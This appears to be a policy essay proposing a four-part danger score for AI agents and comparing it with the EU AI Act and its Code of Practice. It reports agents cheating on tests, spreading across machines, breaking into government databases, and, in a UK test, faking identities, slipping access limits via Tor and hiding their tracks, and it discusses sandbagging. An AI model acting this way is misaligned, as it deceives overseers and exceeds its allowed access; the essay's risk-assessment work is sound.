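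The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving the articles on classifying these models unchanged. Two of the amendments affect agents. The rules for many high-risk AI systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The EU's AI Office has also become the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This should help with classification, because one office can look at the model, its tools and its users together. But critical infrastructure is one of the exceptions, so the change would not cover an agent that helps run a power grid.

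A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers far more than Annex XIII. It lists three groups of possible sources of risk:

- Capabilities, such as hacking, evading oversight and self-replication.
- Propensities, such as lawlessness, collusion with other AI systems and harmful resistance to having its goals changed.
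- Affordances and context, such as tools, computing power, human oversight, the number of users, and how many people might want to misuse the model.

The Code has no formula for combining these, and developers define their own risk tiers. It lists weak oversight as a source of risk and loss of control as one of four risks that every developer has to consider. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and people could use a model they firmly control for any of them.

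AI companies' own safety frameworks put more weight on capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that they generally include tests of certain capabilities. It adds that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The Code's list is similar but also includes manipulation. Like the Act's criteria, these tests can't distinguish between two customers who use the same model.

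| Scheme | Capability | Resources and reach | Aims | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Yes | Partly, through the environment | No | Only through autonomy |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | Left to a separate review | No | Only through supervision |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Reach but not money or compute | No | Only through supervision |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Yes | Tools and number of users | No | Only through autonomy |
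| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through oversight |

### Four scores and a flag for growth

A better classification would score all four factors separately. The scale below is one possible version. An assessor should use only what is known before any harm occurs.

| Score | Capability | Resources and reach | Aims | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow or routine tasks | Could affect a handful of people | Harmless purpose, and the agent behaves well when it can't succeed honestly | Within an hour |
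| 2 | Long tasks, but only easy targets | One organisation or hundreds of people | Harmless purpose, but little evidence of how the agent behaves under pressure | Within a week |
| 3 | Matches a skilled professional at something harmful | Several organisations or thousands of people | Agent readily harms others to get what it wants | Within three months |
| 4 | Defeats strong defences | A service that millions of people use | Harm is part of the purpose | Longer, or never |

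Resources and reach share a score because the score should reflect how many people the agent could affect with the money, compute, accounts and copies it has now. The time needed to stop the agent includes the time needed to notice a problem. An off switch controlled by a criminal doesn't count as a way to stop it.

The agent also gets a flag if its resources or access are growing faster than people can take them away. The flag is separate because a growing agent's scores could be wrong within days. A flagged agent needs a new assessment every day, or every few hours if it is growing very fast.

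The table applies the scale to three real cases and an imaginary agent that can switch parts of a country's power grid on and off. An engineer has to approve everything this agent does and can disconnect it immediately.

| Agent | Capability | Resources and reach | Aims | Time to stop | Growing | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan campaign | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | No sign | 13 | 108 |
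| Hugging Face attack | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes | 13 | 96 |
| Power-grid agent | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | No | 8 | 8 |
| OpenLife agents | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | No | 7 | 8 |

Another assessor might reasonably change several of these scores by a point, which would be enough to reverse the order of the top two. The Hugging Face agents get a 3 for aims because OpenAI's staff had already seen agents using unauthorised channels in May and June, so a careful assessor could have given that score before the attack. They get the flag because they kept recruiting other agents and gaining access to more machines. The Taiwan campaign gets a 3 for time to stop because public warnings came weeks after it began.

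### Adding, multiplying and using thresholds

Adding up the scores puts the power-grid agent only one point above the OpenLife agents, although it could black out a city and they mostly wrote essays. The grid agent is dangerous because of its reach, but its low scores for everything else nearly cancel that out. The problem gets worse with more scores. In a scheme with twelve, like Liu and colleagues', raising one score from 1 to 3 raises the average by only 0.17.

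Adding the scores can also hide a factor that makes an agent safe. Suppose a highly skilled agent wants to do harm but is sealed inside a computer that an engineer can switch off at once. It can't hurt anyone while it stays sealed in, but it might score 4, 1, 4 and 1, for a total of 10, which is more than the grid agent's 8.

Multiplying the scores misranks the agents, even though the factors roughly multiply in real life. The grid agent ties with the OpenLife agents at 8, and the sealed agent still ranks above both, at 16. This happens because the scores are only labels. A reach score of 1 leaves the product unchanged, but the number of people the sealed agent can actually affect is close to zero.

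Adding the scores would work if every point on every scale multiplied harm by the same factor. If each point meant ten times as much harm, for example, two more points would mean 100 times as much. But these scales are much less regular. Going from 1 to 4 for reach could mean going from five people to five million, a millionfold increase. Going from one hour to six months for time to stop is about a 4,400-fold increase.

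An assessor who has reasonable estimates should therefore multiply the estimates instead of the scores, as in the p × r × T model. Suppose the grid agent has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that costs $500 million, and the OpenLife agents have a 5 percent chance of causing $1,000 of damage. With these invented figures, the expected harm is $50,000 a year from the grid agent and $50 from the OpenLife agents, a thousandfold difference that would disappear if both were scored 8.

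Threshold rules are safer when nobody has good estimates, which will often be the case. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should make up for one high-risk property. This is sensible for deciding which agents need safeguards, but it can't rank the agents that cross the threshold, and it flags many agents when there are many scores. If an agent had an independent 10 percent chance of getting the top score on each dimension, its chance of getting at least one top score would be 34 percent with four dimensions and 72 percent with twelve. Real scores tend to rise together, so the true figures would be lower, but a long checklist will still flag more agents than a short one.

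It also helps to have different thresholds for different decisions. Two simple rules would cover the four cases:

- An agent needs permanent safeguards, such as limits on its tools and regular tests of its off switch, if it scores 4 for resources and reach or has the growth flag.
- Someone needs to investigate an agent now if it scores at least 3 for capability, for resources and reach, and for aims.

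The grid agent needs safeguards but not an investigation. Investigators should look into the Taiwan campaign at once. The Hugging Face agents need both safeguards and an investigation, and the OpenLife agents need neither. When there are too many agents to investigate, those that would take longest to stop should usually come first, because delaying those investigations is likely to allow more harm.

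The investigation rule would miss some accidents. For example, a clumsy agent with access to a hospital's records could delete them without much skill or any bad intentions. The safeguards rule would cover that agent only if the hospital's systems served millions of people, so a health regulator might want to set the safeguards threshold at 3.

### Where control alone gives a different ranking

A ranking of the four cases by how little people directed the agents would put the Hugging Face agents first, the OpenLife agents second, the Taiwan campaign third and the grid agent last. The combined classification also puts the Hugging Face agents first, but it puts the OpenLife agents last, below the two cases in which people controlled the agents.

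The biggest difference is in the Taiwan case. The hackers controlled their agents, so a test of control alone would have given a fairly reassuring result, even though the campaign scored high on capability, reach and aims.

The two approaches also disagree about the grid agent, although supervision does make it much safer. If the engineer got bored and began approving everything without looking, the time needed to stop the agent could rise from under an hour to however long it took someone to notice a blackout. A score based only on control would not reflect how much the agent's safety depends on that engineer until the supervision had already failed.

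A classification can only help with agents that somebody knows about. Nobody outside the hacking group could have scored the Taiwan agents in June, because the defenders didn't know they existed. Companies that supply models or rent out computers are more likely to notice such agents early, but they may see only part of what an agent does. If the hackers ran a public model on their own machines, perhaps nobody else would have seen anything until the attack began.

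### Too many flags and out-of-date scores

A classification based only on capability would flag every agent run by a large company, since large companies can afford the best models. If a million agents used the strongest models and a regulator spent two hours reviewing each one, the reviews would keep more than 1,100 people busy for a year. The regulator could instead review only the agents that also had wide reach and whose aims looked worrying on the evidence. If there were 10,000 of these, 11 or 12 people could review them in a year.

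Large companies would still get more attention than small ones, and they probably should, because their agents often reach more people. The permanent safeguards might discourage some useful products. Liu and colleagues mention software that takes notes during medical appointments. Britain's National Health Service introduced it despite its high-risk features and has benefited a lot from it. A high score should therefore lead to suitable safeguards, not a ban.

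Scores can also go out of date quickly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools, memory or users can change an agent's profile even when the underlying model stays the same. Under the Code of Practice, developers address this by running lighter tests at set points, which they can define by time, compute, user access or the tools a model has. An agent's scores could likewise expire when the agent gets a new model, tool or budget, and after three months in any case.

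Gaming is harder to handle. Lassiter and Bent note that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores and that evaluations seldom detect this. An agent that cheats this way will look more capable than it is, so its danger score will err on the side of caution. An assessor who spots the cheating also learns something about the agent's aims, since the Hugging Face attack began with agents trying to cheat on a test.

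The danger is greater if an agent deliberately does badly on a test, or if a company barely tries to get good results from it. The Code asks developers to guard against both, and to use testers who are at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. It suggests that testers usually need at least 20 working days. That is reasonable before a major release, but far too slow for a company that changes its agent's tools every week.

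A company could also lower its scores by splitting one powerful agent into several weaker ones. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any member, but this won't always be enough. One agent might be able to read confidential files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the files. Each might be fairly harmless alone, but together they could leak the files. Zheng and colleagues have a better rule for capability, which is to assess the whole system instead of its parts. The same rule makes sense for reach.

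### Unknown aims and emergencies

Aims will usually be the least reliable of the four scores, so assessors should raise it as soon as they see credible signs of a harmful purpose, but lower it to 1 only on evidence that an outsider can check. An agent with unknown aims would get a 2. If it also had top scores for capability and reach, a cautious regulator might treat that 2 as a 3 until the operator provided some evidence about its aims.

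In an emergency, a yes-or-no test of control is better than a fuller assessment, which there may be no time for. If an agent is doing $1 million of damage a day, each hour spent on assessment allows about $42,000 more damage, so it makes more sense to find out whether anyone can stop the agent and, if so, have them stop it.

It is better to ask whether somebody who wants to stop the agent is doing so now than whether somebody controls it or could stop it. Somebody was in control of the agent in Taiwan, and OpenAI could have stopped its agents throughout the Hugging Face attack, although nobody there was doing so.

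Responders can use the answer to decide what to do first, but not to estimate how much harm to expect, and they still need that estimate if two emergencies happen at once. Organisations can save time by scoring their important agents in advance. A responder could then look up an agent's reach in seconds, and also check whether switching it off might do harm, as it could if a power grid depended on it.

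### Whether a danger score lets companies off the hook

Some critics think that discussion of uncontrolled agents helps the companies that make them. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that AI can't act independently, and that "rogue" wrongly implies that an agent decided to do something forbidden. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got into government databases while gathering data, Higgins pointed out that nothing suggested the company had restricted them from hacking. On this view, the agents used whatever means they had, and the company is at fault for leaving those means open. Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

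Higgins is right that a company chooses its agents' tasks, tools and restrictions, and "uncontrolled" can sound as if nobody was responsible. But Higgins also suggests that OpenAI left the agents able to hack because it wanted to see what they would do. Carelessness explains the same facts at least as well.

The claim that the agents broke no restrictions also doesn't fit every incident. Moody's article describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to persuade a project maintainer to approve the code, and used Tor, an anonymity network, to get around some of the limits on its internet access. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A forecaster would want to know about this behavior whether or not "rogue" is the right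 word for it.

A danger score and a judgement about responsibility have different purposes. Engineers rate a dam's hazard by how many people would be in the way if it burst, so a dam above a large town gets a high rating even if its owner has maintained it perfectly. If it bursts, a court will ask whether the owner skipped inspections. Similarly, the grid agent gets a 4 for reach although its operator has done nothing wrong, and a company that ignores complaints about a weak agent may deserve a lot of blame even though the agent's scores are low.

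A company might still cite a high score for time to stop as proof that it could not have prevented the harm. To make this harder, each agent's record should include the organisation responsible for it, who chose its tools and who was supposed to be watching it. The organisation's name should not affect the scores. If an agent takes weeks to stop because its developer never built a reliable way to stop it, the high score is evidence against the developer.
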